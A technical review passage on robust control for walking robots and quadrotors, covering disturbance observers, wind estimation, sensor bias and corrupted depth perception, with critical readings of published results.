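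Zeng and colleagues try to damp errors in the policy's representation of the world. Their method, CMR, trains an encoder φ that compresses the noisy observations, including recent history and a height map of the terrain, into a short list of numbers. For two situations s and s′, the loss penalizes any failure of their codes to move closer together in the next step:

L_contraction = max( 0, ‖φ(s_t+1) − φ(s′_t+1)‖² − κ² ‖φ(s_t) − φ(s′_t)‖² )

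The experiments used κ = 0.1, which requires the distance to shrink tenfold in each step. An encoder could satisfy this by giving every situation the same code, which would be useless for walking. A second, contrastive loss therefore keeps the codes of different situations distinguishable. The engineer has to balance the two losses, and Zeng and colleagues gave the contraction loss a weight of 0.05.

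In simulation, the team compared CMR with LCP, plain PPO and HIM, which also learns an internal code but doesn't require contraction. When they doubled the height-map noise used in training, a G1 with CMR covered 7.0 (presumably metres) on uneven ground, compared with 5.8 for LCP, 2.3 for HIM and 0.1 for PPO. CMR also used the least joint power. With slight noise on all sensors, at 1% of the standard level, the distances were 7.2 for CMR, 4.9 for LCP, 1.3 for HIM and 0.2 for PPO, but LCP used slightly less power than CMR.

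The PPO policy failed at 1% noise, which suggests that it had barely learned to walk, so it is not a useful baseline. LCP is the more meaningful comparison, and CMR's lead over it is substantial. But Zeng and colleagues did not report results on a real robot, and in a second simulator CMR's tracking error was only slightly lower than HIM's (2.36 compared with 2.51).

The theory behind CMR gives a limit on lost reward that doesn't grow exponentially with time. It requires the reward to depend smoothly on the code, so it is of little use for a robot whose code stays steady while its body falls. The policy also receives the raw readings alongside the code, and a contraction loss on the encoder doesn't limit how the policy responds to those readings. In one experiment, contrary to the theory, a larger κ, which means weaker contraction, reduced oscillation and improved stability.

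### Telling too much smoothing from too little

With too little smoothing, the actions change rapidly while the robot stands still or walks steadily. Too much smoothing can make the robot recover slowly, build up tracking error or lean persistently in wind. An oscillation score alone can't detect excessive smoothing because the motor signals still look smooth.

It is best to train several policies with increasing amounts of smoothing and give each the same tests: one set with sensor noise but no pushes, and another with pushes and steady forces but no sensor noise. Useful measures are how much the actions change under noise, how long the robot takes to recover from a push, and the share of pushes it survives. More smoothing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the change in actions without worsening recovery time or survival.

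In Panchal and colleagues' tests of DeCap, making the penalty rise more steeply near the limits reduced the share of steps in which an arm action changed too fast from 0.12% to 0.03%, but increased the velocity error from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s. An even steeper penalty increased the error to 0.38 m/s with almost no further gain in smoothness.

Too much smoothing can also make motion jerky. When the penalty started at 50% of each limit instead of 70%, training collapsed. The arm actions exceeded their limit in 4% of steps, and the velocity error rose to 0.40 m/s. If a policy becomes both rougher and less accurate after smoothing is increased, the next step should be to loosen the limit.

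## Estimating wind and pushes and compensating for them

A controller can avoid part of the trade-off between resisting wind and ignoring sensor noise by estimating the outside force and countering it separately. Designers can then set the feedback gain to suit the sensors. Few robots can measure the outside force, so the software on most robots has to infer it from their motion.

### Inferring a force from motion

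Known forces predict an acceleration, and any gap between the predicted and the measured acceleration reveals an unknown force. For a quadrotor, *A flow disturbance estimation and rejection strategy for multirotors with round-trip trajectories* (2020) writes this as

f_d = m R α − Σ f_i

Here m is the mass, α is the accelerometer reading, R is the rotation from the aircraft's axes to the ground's, and Σ f_i is the combined thrust of the four propellers. The equation has no weight term because an accelerometer doesn't register gravity. In calm air the two terms cancel, and in wind the remainder f_d is the drag. Small aircraft rarely measure thrust, so the calculation uses the commanded thrust, and any thrust lost to a worn propeller or a weak battery looks like an outside force.

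A calculation of this kind is called a disturbance observer. Most observers also filter their output, and the one-variable robot from earlier shows why. Its reading is y = x + n, and the part of its motion that the model can't explain is

r(t) = y(t+1) − 1.05 y(t) − u(t)

With a perfect sensor, r equals the wind d. At each step, the observer moves its estimate a fraction ℓ of the way toward r, and the controller subtracts the estimate from its action. The table uses a feedback gain of 1.

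| Observer | Final lean from steady wind | Time to halve the initial lean | Lean from white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05d | Never | 1.0σ |
| Slow, ℓ = 0.1 | 0 | About 7 steps | 1.1σ |
| Fast, ℓ = 1 | 0 | 1 step | 2.2σ |

Both observers eventually remove the lean from steady wind, which feedback alone can't do at any gain. The fast observer more than doubles the lean from noise because r contains two false readings, n(t+1) and −1.05 n(t). The slow observer adds little noise but takes longer to counter a gust. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi et al., 2022) describes the same tradeoff between lag and amplified noise in force estimators for real quadrotors.

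A policy with memory can also adapt to a disturbance without computing a force, by using the disturbance's effects on its recent observations and actions. This is implicit estimation, whereas an explicit observer outputs an estimate in physical units. A fast inner loop can counter an unexpected acceleration between policy steps.

### Inferring conditions from recent motion

The best-known implicit method is Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used in *RMA* to make a 12 kg Unitree A1 quadruped adapt within a fraction of a second. They first trained a policy with information available only in simulation: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the terrain height. An encoder compresses these 17 numbers into eight, which the policy receives along with its ordinary observation.

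They then trained a second network, the adaptation module, to predict the eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. During this training, the simulated robot walks using the module's predictions, which are poor at first, so the module also learns from stumbles. Stumbles would be rare in data from a robot that always had the correct values.

In simulation, where conditions changed about once a second, the adaptive policy succeeded in 73.5% of episodes. A policy trained only with domain randomization succeeded in 62.4%, and one given the true eight numbers succeeded in 76.2%. Predicting the 17 physical quantities themselves worked worse, at 56.5%. Several of these quantities can have the same effect on the robot's motion, and the policy only needs enough information to respond correctly. On hardware, the A1 carried up to 12 kg, as much as its own weight,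 and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs.

None of the 17 numbers represents an outside force. The module could respond to a steady wind only if its effects resembled something from training, such as an off-centre payload, and that response might be wrong for wind. The module also updates only ten times a second, so the policy's ordinary feedback must handle the start of a gust. Kumar and colleagues report that larger disturbances, such as a sudden drop on stairs, sometimes made the robot fall.

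*PA-LOCO* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the outside force to the inputs of the teacher policy for a Unitree Go1 quadruped. One encoder processes the force over the last ten steps, and separate encoders process the terrain and the robot's state. A student policy learns to reproduce the encoders' outputs and the teacher's actions from one second of joint and IMU readings. A small third network, trained last, adds a correction to the student's actions.

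The team tested the real robot by swinging a bottle of water on a 2.65-metre pendulum into its side as it walked at 1 m/s.

| Bottle | Policy | Stayed up | Sideways displacement | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 kg | Domain randomization | 9 of 10 | 0.33 m | 1.06 s |
| 2.2 kg | PA-LOCO | 10 of 10 | 0.16 m | 0.45 s |
| 4.6 kg | Domain randomization | 3 of 7 | 1.46 m | 1.98 s |
| 4.6 kg | PA-LOCO | 9 of 10 | 0.59 m | 0.75 s |

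Without the third network, the robot survived 8 of 10 hits from the heavier bottle and recovered in 0.89 seconds, so most of the benefit came from the earlier stages. The robot also lowered its body after an impact when controlled by PA-LOCO, but not when controlled by the policy trained with domain randomization.

A version with one encoder for everything was stable in simulation but so unstable on the real robot that the team couldn't measure its performance. It struggled there when the velocity command changed quickly. The team attributes the instability to using a single code, which mixes the effects of outside forces with those of other changes, such as a new velocity.

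Wind pushes on a robot for longer than a water bottle does. In simulation, the student's codes formed distinct groups under constant forces of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 N, so they carry information about steady loads. But the team did not report how well the robot walked under those loads.

### Neural-Fly, a precedent from adaptive control

Neural-Fly estimates aerodynamic force explicitly, and it isn't reinforcement learning. It extends adaptive control, in which a hand-designed controller adjusts a few of its own parameters during operation. O'Connell and colleagues model the force as

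f̂ = φ(x) â

where φ is a neural network that turns the quadrotor's velocity, orientation and motor commands, together written x, into a set of typical force patterns. The weights â set how much each pattern contributes in the current wind. The team trained φ on 12 minutes of flight data from six wind conditions. In flight, the network stays fixed and only the weights change, in response to the tracking error and to the gap between predicted and measured force.

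In a wind tunnel with winds of up to 12.1 m/s, the learned controller's average tracking error was 66% lower than with a conventional nonlinear controller, 42% lower than with L1 adaptive control, and 35% lower than with incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI). L1 adaptive control and INDI also estimate the force, but without learned patterns. By these figures, INDI alone removed roughly half of the conventional controller's error. A learned controller should therefore be compared with one that estimates the force by simple means, because comparing it with a controller that makes no estimate overstates the benefit of learning.

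### A policy that receives a wind estimate

Al Tasim and Sun's simulated quadrotor estimates the wind's speed and direction instead of its force. The estimator, a gated recurrent unit (a neural network with memory), processes the last six seconds of sensor readings and commands. Its inputs also include the unexplained force described above and averages over the previous 10 and 30 seconds. The network predicts the mean wind, and these long averages were decisive for its accuracy because they smooth out gusts and leave the drag caused by the mean wind.

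The team then froze the estimator and trained a policy with PPO. The policy adds up to 10 N of thrust and up to 5 N·m of torque about each axis to the output of the aircraft's conventional PD controller. If the policy outputs zero, the aircraft flies as it would under the PD controller alone.

The main test had 225 flights, one for each combination of five flight patterns, five wind speeds, three turbulence intensities and three random seeds. The team repeated each flight under three controllers, keeping the wind and sensor noise the same. The table gives the horizontal RMSE in metres.

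| Mean wind at 10 m | PD controller alone | With policy, wind inputs set to zero | With policy and wind estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 8 m/s | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 12 m/s | 2.74 | 1.68 | 1.03 |
| All flights | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

The full system had a smaller error than the baseline in every flight. Al Tasim and Sun attribute 48% of the improvement to the wind estimate and the rest to the policy's better use of its other inputs.

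In light wind, however, the estimate can increase the error. A separate set of 144 flights climbed to as much as 600 metres. At a nominal wind speed of 3 m/s, the horizontal error was 0.409 metres with the wind estimate, 0.398 without it and 0.576 for the baseline. The estimate's share of the improvement over the baseline was therefore −7%. Al Tasim and Sun explain that the wind inputs acted as noise when there was little wind to counter. The drag law makes this plausible, because an estimate that is 1 m/s too high overstates the force by 78% in a 3 m/s wind but by only 17% in a 12 m/s wind.

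The paper probably overstates the accuracy of the estimates the policy receives. The estimator's reported error of 0.40 m/s in level flight is what remains after averaging over a whole flight. The error for a single six-second window is 1.05 m/s. The policy queries the estimator at every control step and smooths the result with a three-second filter, so the error in its inputs is probably closer to 1.05 m/s.

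#### A baseline that must drift

The PD controller has no integral action (it doesn't add up past errors), so it pushes against the wind only after the wind has moved the aircraft off course. Its position gain is 5, which presumably means 5 m/s² of correction for each metre of error. A 12 m/s wind accelerates the 2.59 kg aircraft at 1.29 m/s², so the aircraft settles 0.26 metres off its path. In one flight shown in the paper, the wind at the aircraft's height was 1.6 times the nominal speed. At that ratio, a nominal 12 m/s wind would actually be 19 m/s, and the offset would be 0.66 metres.

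Integral action would remove this offset without any learning. It wouldn't remove the whole 2.74-metre error, because gusts, the aircraft's own speed through the air and its tilt limit must also contribute. The policy may have an advantage on tilt as well, since its added torque could tilt the aircraft beyond the 35 degrees that the baseline is allowed to command.

The missing integral action matters most in the strongest winds. At nominal speeds of 13 to 15 m/s, above the policy's training range, the average error was 1.30 metres with the policy and 5.19 metres without it. The baseline's worst flight had an error of 47 metres. Al Tasim and Sun acknowledge that the baseline's collapse accounts for much of this difference.

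#### Setting the wind inputs to zero

The middle and last columns of the table come from the same policy, but for the middle column its two wind inputs were set to zero. Zero is a valid value that means calm air, and the policy had learned to rely on these inputs, so in a 12 m/s wind it received strong evidence that there was no wind.

A policy trained without wind inputs would have learned to use other evidence, such as the tracking error and the tilt needed to hold position. It could well have scored better than 0.99 metres, in which case less of the improvement would be due to the wind estimate. Al Tasim and Sun call their comparison conservative because it avoids chance differences between two training runs. That is an advantage, but the comparison measures how much this policy depends on the estimate, which can exceed the gain over a policy trained without it. A fairer test would train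 a second policy without the estimate and give it the same six seconds of history.

### An inner loop that responds to acceleration

GustPilot uses no wind estimate in its policy. A PPO policy chooses a velocity that should take the 50-gram drone through the next gate, and an INDI controller on board follows it. The controller updates its thrust with

τ_new = τ_f + (a_c − a_f)

Here τ_f is the recent thrust per kilogram, a_f the measured acceleration and a_c the acceleration needed to reach the target velocity. The subscript f marks filtered signals.

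Suppose the drone is hovering when a 3.5 m/s wind hits and accelerates it at 1.8 m/s². Since a_c is close to zero, the update adds 1.8 m/s² of thrust in the opposite direction, and the drone tilts to provide it. Once the drone has tilted, the measured acceleration returns to zero, but the correction remains because τ_f now includes it. A second update corrects rotation in the same way, using angular acceleration and torque.

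The update can be rearranged as τ_new = a_c − (a_f − τ_f). The term in brackets is the acceleration that thrust doesn't explain, which comes from gravity and wind, so INDI contains a simple disturbance observer. It needs no wind model and can respond before a position error develops, but it does need filters because accelerometers and differentiated gyroscope signals are noisy. With the 6 Hz cutoff that GustPilot uses, the filter delays the measured acceleration by about 38 milliseconds, which is short compared with the 0.4 seconds it takes to cross the core of a fan's jet at 1 m/s.

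Habel and colleagues compared INDI with the drone's default proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Both had the same type of policy, with the same inputs, reward and training procedure. They flew each controller ten times in each of four scenarios, for 80 real flights in all.

| Scenario | INDI, flights completed | PID, flights completed | INDI, success score | PID, success score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
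| Six gates, no wind | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 98.8% | 88.9% |
| Six gates, four fixed fans | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 97.2% | 0% |
| Four gates, one fan following the drone | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| Four gates, one of them moving, with a following fan | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 90.0% | 0% |

The paper reports average scores of 94.6% for INDI and 36.0% for PID, although the four PID scores average 36.8%. Each score is the mean of the shares of flights completed, gates passed and gates not hit. If a controller completes no flights in a scenario, it scores zero there, however many gates it passed. Without that rule, PID would average about 55%, based on the listed misses and hits. The number of completed flights is a clearer measure. INDI completed 39 of 40 flights and PID completed 15 of 40.

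The PID drones faced weaker wind than the INDI drones in the third scenario, because the person moving the fan brought it within 0.45 metres of the INDI drones but only within 0.98 metres of the PID drones. The wind peaked at 3.5 m/s for INDI and 1.67 m/s for PID, so the PID drones failed in wind with less than a quarter of the peak force that the INDI drones faced.

Unlike the Oklahoma baseline, PID includes integral action, but that alone is evidently not enough in a narrow jet, where the load changes before the sum of past errors can build up. The drone's default settings may also have suited the task poorly, as the team did not report tuning them for wind.

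A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and velocity in all of these flights, so position sensing was nearly perfect. This helps INDI in particular. An accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² would make the controller tilt the drone slightly in still air, but accurate velocity feedback would limit the resulting drift to about 1.4 centimetres per second. The controller's integral term would then remove the drift. Outdoors, an onboard filter would have to estimate velocity partly from the same accelerometer, so the bias could affect both the acceleration and velocity signals. Habel and colleagues list onboard state estimation as future work.

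### Disturbance observers on legged robots

A hovering drone has only its thrust to account for, but a walking robot must account for the forces of the ground on its feet, which are far larger than the wind's and which many robots can't measure reliably. Acceleration is also harder to obtain, because the robot has to calculate it from changes in joint speed, which magnifies noise.

Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, avoid calculating acceleration by tracking momentum. Their observer for the Unitree G1 humanoid amounts to

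τ̂(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ_m + β + τ̂) dt ]

where p is the robot's momentum, τ_m the motor torques and β the effects of gravity and of the robot's own motion. The bracket compares the momentum the robot has gained with what the known forces and the current estimate would have given it. If the two differ, the estimate changes until they match.

The result is 35 numbers: three forces and three torques on the body, and one torque for each of 29 joints. The team divides them by the robot's weight or by the motors' maximum torques and gives them to the policy as extra inputs. The policy learns to use these inputs by training first without outside forces and then with gradually stronger ones.

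A larger K makes the observer faster but noisier. On the real robot, K is 3 per second, and a 1 Hz filter smooths the output. The observer and filter together delay the estimate by about half a second, so it works better for steady wind and payloads than for sudden pushes.

In simulation, the team pulled on the robot's torso with constant forces of up to 60 N for ten seconds as it walked, compared with a maximum of 40 N in training. An 18 m/s wind would exert 60 N on a robot with a drag area of 0.3 m², which makes this one of the closest published tests to wind on a walking humanoid. The policy followed its speed command more closely and drifted less than an otherwise identical policy without the estimate, especially under the stronger forces.

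With this policy, the real G1 leaned against a pull on its torso and walked straighter while carrying 1 to 4 kg in one hand. Lyu and colleagues ran three trials per condition and did not measure the pulls. The observer's errors were larger than in simulation, which they attribute to joint friction and inaccurate motor models. The system also depends on lidar for the robot's velocity, so it isn't blind.

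ADAPT doesn't separate ground forces from other outside forces, which limits it in steady wind. Its tests don't isolate this limitation. When the robot stands still in wind, friction at the feet balances the wind, so the net horizontal force is zero and the wind can't be detected from the body's six numbers. It can be detected only from the joint torques, because the legs carry an uneven load.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, treat foot forces separately. They estimate these forces from the joint torques and the IMU, and use them in an observer that assigns everything else to twelve disturbance torques, one per joint. The estimate serves two purposes. It corrects the motor torques directly,

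τ = k_p (q_des − q) − k_d q̇ − τ̂_d

and the policy receives it as an input. Both corrections are active during training, so the policy learns to walk with them. The policy also receives an implicit code inferred from its last 40 observations, much as in Rapid Motor Adaptation.

The team trained policies for the 11.6 kg Lite3 quadruped on flat ground, with at most 3 kg of extra mass. It also compared them with HIMLoco, the implicit method called HIM earlier, but only in simulation. The velocity errors are averages over eleven simulated conditions with heavy payloads, a shifted centre of mass or weak motors.

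| Policy | Velocity error, simulation | Recovery from an 80 N push, simulation | Largest payload, real robot | 14 cm step down, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit code only | 0.377 m/s | 204 ms | 7.5 kg | 0 of 5 |
| HIMLoco | 0.198 m/s | 300 ms | – | – |
| Torque correction, estimate not given to the policy | 0.241 m/s | 144 ms | 11 kg | 4 of 5 |
| PACE | 0.162 m/s | 72 ms | 11.5 kg | 5 of 5 |

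On the real robot, most of the increase in payload came from the torque correction. Giving the policy the estimate too added only half a kilogram, but it let the robot descend 16 cm steps in all five trials, while the robot failed every trial with the correction alone. On large rocks, the correction alone did slightly better, succeeding in four of five trials compared with three. In simulation, HIMLoco tracked velocity better than the torque correction alone, so an explicit estimate isn't always better than an implicit one.

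The quick recovery from the push can't be due mainly to an accurate estimate. The error in PACE's disturbance estimate decays exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, and the push lasted 0.48 seconds. In that time, the estimate of a constant disturbance would have reached only 38% of the true value. Han and colleagues likewise credit the recovery to the combined response of the policy and the correction.

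*Enhancing Robustness of Locomotion Policy for Quadrupedal Robot With Deep Disturbance Observer* (Muhamad, Kusuma et al., 2025) replaces the equations of motion with a neural network that approximates the quadruped's inverse model, which gives the command that would normally produce an observed motion. A gap between that command and the one actually sent indicates a disturbance. A second network estimates body velocity. The team trained all the networks under normal conditions, then tested them under altered ones in another simulator and on a real robot. The system tracked velocity better than the baseline in these tests. A learned inverse model saves the work of deriving equations, but motions that were rare in its training data can produce a gap even without a disturbance.

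### Sensor bias mistaken for force

An observer counts every mismatch between model and measurement as an outside force, even when a faulty sensor causes it. On the Oklahoma quadrotor, an accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² would produce a false force estimate of 0.13 N, equal to the drag from a 2.4 m/s wind. If the controller countered that force without position feedback, the aircraft would drift 2.5 metres in ten seconds.

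For a standing humanoid, an error in the estimated vertical is more serious. If the software misjudges a 35 kg robot's lean by 1 degree, with the centre of mass 0.7 metres up, the expected load on the ankles is wrong by 4.2 N·m. A steady 5.7 m/s wind acting on a drag area of 0.3 m² produces the same discrepancy, so ankle torque alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

With a biased sensor, the one-variable robot settles at a lean where the sensor reads upright. It would topple from that lean if the controller weren't holding it in place. Since the sensor shows no lean, the observer treats the controller's extra effort as a response to an outside push and keeps compensating. The observer therefore removes all of the lean caused by wind but makes the lean caused by sensor bias permanent.

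Estimating the sensor bias along with outside forces can help, but error caused by one can end up in the estimate of the other. *The Kinetics Observer* (2024) describes an estimator for legged robots that infers both outside forces and gyroscope bias. When the gyroscope drifted during walking, the estimate of its bias about the vertical axis stopped improving because the estimator attributed most of the error to a disturbance force.

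El-Hussieny (2026), in *Moving Horizon Estimation and Constrained Model Predictive Control*, tested estimating disturbances and sensor bias together on a simulated robot that balances on two wheeled legs. The robot uses a conventional controller without reinforcement learning. Every 10 milliseconds, the estimator finds the outside force, torque on the body and gyroscope bias, each within set limits, that best fit the last quarter of a second of readings. The bias estimate converged slowly.

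The force estimate still reduced drift substantially. With an unknown 2 kg payload and a 10 N headwind, a standard controller given the robot's exact state but no force estimate drifted 81 centimetres. The same controller with noisy sensors and the estimator drifted 10 centimetres, and one that also planned within the motors' torque limits drifted 6. Integral action on position might have made up for the missing estimate, as in the Oklahoma study.

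Compensation also made falls more likely. Across twelve combinations of payload and wind, the standard controller never fell without a force estimate, although it drifted by more than two metres in the worst case. With the estimator it fell three times, and the controller with torque limits fell once. All four falls occurred with the heaviest payload, 3 kg. The robot may have fallen partly because holding position takes wheel torque that it also needs for balance.

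Impacts cause similar confusion. El-Hussieny ignores the accelerometer whenever its reading differs from gravity by more than 1.5 m/s², so that a hard landing doesn't change the estimated tilt. When Han and colleagues computed the disturbance directly from reconstructed accelerations, without the observer's smoothing, the real Lite3 quickly lost its balance and fell. Even with the observer, PACE can attribute an error to the wrong source. Each leg has three joints, and the software converts their three torque mismatches into the three components of a foot force. An error in a measured motor torque therefore looks like a push from the ground, unless it implies an impossible force, such as the ground pulling on the foot.

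Turning the robot can help separate accelerometer bias from wind, because the bias turns with the robot while the wind keeps its direction relative to the ground. This may be one reason the Oklahoma estimator was most accurate when the aircraft flew in circles (an error of 0.34 m/s) and least accurate when it flew a racetrack pattern with long straight legs (0.51 m/s). To use this, an aircraft can circle before it starts a task, and a walking robot can turn on the spot.

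If the robot can't do that, the simulator should run the observer on biased readings during training, so that the policy learns how far to trust the estimate. ADAPT's training does this to some extent, with constant encoder errors of up to 0.015 radians. The training ranges listed for PACE cover mass, friction and motor strength but no sensor errors.

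## Walking with corrupted cameras, depth sensors and state estimates

A camera fault can register as terrain in a walking controller, just as sensor bias can register as wind in a force observer. The robot then lifts a foot over an obstacle that isn't there or puts it down where there is no ground. Cameras and lidar are still worth carrying, because a robot that detects a step before touching it can walk faster and climb higher.

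### How a false height becomes a false step

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues described the sensor faults that affected their ANYmal quadruped outdoors. Stereo cameras need visible texture, so they struggle with plain, overexposed or dark surfaces. Cameras that measure distance by timing reflected light often miss dark surfaces and become noisy in sunlight. False depth readings from a reflective metal floor created a trench in the terrain map.

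The map also has limits. It stores one height per location, so a branch above the path appears as a tall obstacle, and soft vegetation or deep snow appears as solid ground. The sensors are mounted on the robot's body and can't measure ground behind an edge, which leaves holes in the map, especially when the robot walks uphill.

To join successive scans into a map, the software also needs the robot's position, which it estimates partly from leg motion on the assumption that planted feet don't slip. When they do slip, the estimate drifts and the map shifts. Let h(x) be the true ground height at a distance x ahead of the robot. If the estimated position is too far forward by δ, the policy receives

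ĥ(x) = h(x + δ)

Suppose the robot is climbing stairs that are each 17 centimetres high, its feet have slipped, and δ is 10 centimetres. The policy aims a foot 5 centimetres past the mapped edge of the next stair. The real edge is 10 centimetres farther away, so the foot lands 5 centimetres short of it, on a surface 17 centimetres lower than expected. The body lurches forward, and on its next swing the foot may hit the stair it missed.

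### A learned gate between sight and touch

Miki and colleagues trained their controller with a teacher and a student, as PA-LOCO later did. The teacher received perfect terrain heights, contact forces, friction and outside forces. The student received proprioception and 208 deliberately corrupted height samples, 52 around each foot.

The student's central part is a belief encoder, a network with memory that combines both kinds of signal into an estimate of the robot's situation:

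b′, h_next = RNN(p, v, h)

α = sigmoid(g_a(b′))

b = g_b(b′) + α ⊙ v

Here p is the proprioception, v is a list of 96 features computed from the height samples, and h is the network's memory. The functions g_a and g_b are small networks, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of α lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate, controlling how much of one visual feature passes into the belief b. When the entries are near 0, the belief depends mostly on current and past proprioception, but vision still has some influence because v also enters the recurrent network.

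The gate learns to block misleading features without labels that mark height samples as good or bad. Training minimizes the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, plus half the squared error of a decoder that reconstructs the true terrain and the other hidden quantities from b. Blocking misleading features reduces both errors.

The corruption came in three conditions, with errors that grew over the course of training. The table gives their final typical sizes. (The paper lists seven values for eight noise settings, so these figures assume that the missing value is not among the first four.)

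| Simulated map | Share of training | Height error shared by one foot's samples | Further error in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 4 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Shifted by drift or soft ground | 30% | 10 cm | 0.5 cm |
| No useful information | 10% | 30 cm | 10 cm |

The program redraws these errors at every step, but real map errors persist. The team therefore added errors that last a whole episode and height offsets that vary between patches of ground, as they would at the edge of deep snow. A student can't average these errors out, so it has to learn to compare the map with what its feet touch.

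In tests with misleading objects, the robot corrected its estimate of the ground height after touching them. It stepped onto a foam block that looked solid, sank in, and lowered its estimate, which stayed lower after the foot left the foam. A block of clear acrylic was nearly invisible to the sensors, so the robot walked as if on flat ground until a foot hit the block, then raised its estimate and stepped up. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but stayed upright.

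With working sensors, the controller reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 centimetres high, while the blind controller of Lee and colleagues began to fail at 20 centimetres. It also walked at 1.2 m/s on flat ground, twice as fast as the blind controller.

The robot then hiked a 2.2-kilometre loop on Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, with 120 metres of ascent and slopes of up to 38%. It reached the summit in 31 minutes, compared with the 35 minutes signposted for human hikers, and finished the loop in 78 minutes, compared with 76 in a hiking planner. It didn't fall, although overhanging vegetation sometimes badly distorted the map. People stepped in only to reattach a shoe and change batteries.

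The hike had no comparison robot, so the gate's contribution there is unknown. In a simulated comparison averaged over ten terrains, the gate brought the student's actions 11.5% closer to the teacher's when the height noise was small, but only 4.5% closer when it was large. A student without a gate also learns to cope with bad vision, so the gate's main benefit is apparently that it lets the student make more use of good vision.

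### A student that doesn't slow down

Miki and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may step off a narrow ledge because the policy treats the hidden ground beyond the edge as a continuous surface.

Brunner, Miki and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, trace the lack of caution to imitation. The teacher always has a perfect view of the terrain, so it has no reason to walk as if unsure of the ground. Given an observation o, the action with the smallest expected squared difference from the teacher's is the average of what the teacher would do on every terrain that fits o:

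a(o) = E[ a_teacher | o ]

To simplify, suppose the action is just a walking speed. There is a 90% chance of flat ground ahead, where the teacher walks at 1 m/s, and a 10% chance of a pit, where it stops. The student slows only to 0.9 m/s despite the risk of falling, because the imitation loss measures distance from the teacher's action and doesn't account for how harmful a fall would be.

The proposed remedy has two parts. First, the decoder predicts a variance σ² along with each terrain quantity ŷ, using the loss

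½ (ŷ − y)² / σ² + ½ log σ²

For a given error, this loss is smallest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns how wrong it is likely to be. The team adds a second measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among several versions of the network. The student receives the total uncertainty as an input and trains further by reinforcement learning. At this stage falls reduce its reward, so acting cautiously can increase its reward.

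In simulation, the robot had to cross flat ground with a patch of corrupted height readings in the middle, 20 times at each noise level. It didn't learn to avoid the patch without the further training. After that training, it slowed down, took smaller steps, walked around the patch or backed away. A policy with the uncertainty input did this at lower noise levels than a policy without it. A real ANYmal standing on a box did not follow a command to walk over the hidden edge. When its front camera was taped over, it didn't walk forward until its side cameras had captured the ground ahead.

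These tests don't measure the downside of caution. The simulated patch was flat, so the robot got its score by stopping at ground it could have crossed. In falling snow, such a robot might hardly move. Brunner and colleagues suggest that it should learn to turn and look instead of just stopping.

### Falling back on touch

*PROOF* instead changes the teacher by randomly removing its terrain map during training, so the teacher also learns to walk blind and can demonstrate this to the student. The student uses depth images to predict the teacher's terrain features and a variance, which is trained with the loss above. A gate then either passes the features on or sets them all to zero. It opens when its score reaches 0.8 and closes when the score falls below 0.5, and the gap between these thresholds keeps it from switching rapidly back and forth.

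Under severe image corruption, a simulated quadruped trained with the full method crossed slopes, stairs and rough ground in 95% to 100% of runs, depending on the terrain. A student trained with the blinded teacher but without the variance or gate succeeded in 73% to 96%. When the teacher had never been blinded, the student always failed. Most of the robustness therefore came from imitating a blind gait, and the variance and gate added the rest.

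Training the gate requires examples labelled as corrupted. *VB-Com* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids such labels by giving a humanoid two separate policies, one that uses a height map and one that is blind. Two other networks predict each policy's future reward from proprioception alone, and the robot switches to the blind policy when the predicted reward of the height-map policy drops. A false map can't corrupt these predictions directly, but they drop only after proprioception shows a problem. That leaves a two-legged robot little time to react, and Ren and colleagues point out that humanoids are more prone than quadrupeds to falls they can't recover from.

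A robot walking blind can't cross a gap it hasn't detected. *CAP* (2026) tested this on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with heavily corrupted depth images that still held some information. A controller that switched to blind walking succeeded 81% of the time on stairs but never on gaps, platforms or hurdles. CAP, which cleans up the images and keeps using them, averaged 97.9% success across the four terrains. It had trained on much noisier images than the switching controller, but this explains only a small part of the difference, since a version of CAP without that training still averaged 89.2%.

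### Learning to clean the depth image

Researchers usually clean depth images with filters they tune by hand. The software for Intel's RealSense D435i, a common camera on legged robots, offers six types of filter with 12 to 24 interdependent settings. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *DAWN* that the best settings vary with lighting, surface and distance, and that papers seldom report them.

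DAWN trains a world model to filter noise out of depth images. A world model is a network that compresses camera images and body signals into a code and predicts how that code will change. It normally learns by reconstructing its own input, but DAWN gives it a noisy depth image and trains it to reconstruct the clean one, which a simulator can supply. A penalty limits how much information the code can hold. Since noise doesn't help reconstruct the clean image, training tends to leave it out of the code.

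A second, contrastive loss aligns the codes of clean and noisy images. If c is the code of a clean image and n the code of the noisy version of the same scene, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(c, n)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(c, v_j)/τ) ]

where sim measures how similar two codes are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all other codes v_j in the batch, including n. It is small when c is close to n and far from the codes of other scenes. Both losses apply only in training, so they add no computation on the robot.

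The simulated noise combines random errors of 1 centimetre, missing pixels at the edges of objects, and stray points in the distance. Choi and colleagues compared DAWN with WMP, the world-model controller they based it on. The simulation column in the table gives success on the hardest stairs, gaps and steps, calculated from the reported differences. In the outdoor trials, a Unitree Go1 quadruped used raw depth images with all the camera's filters off.

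| Training | Simulation, hardest level | Stairs, 18 cm | Gap, 70 cm | Step, 45 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
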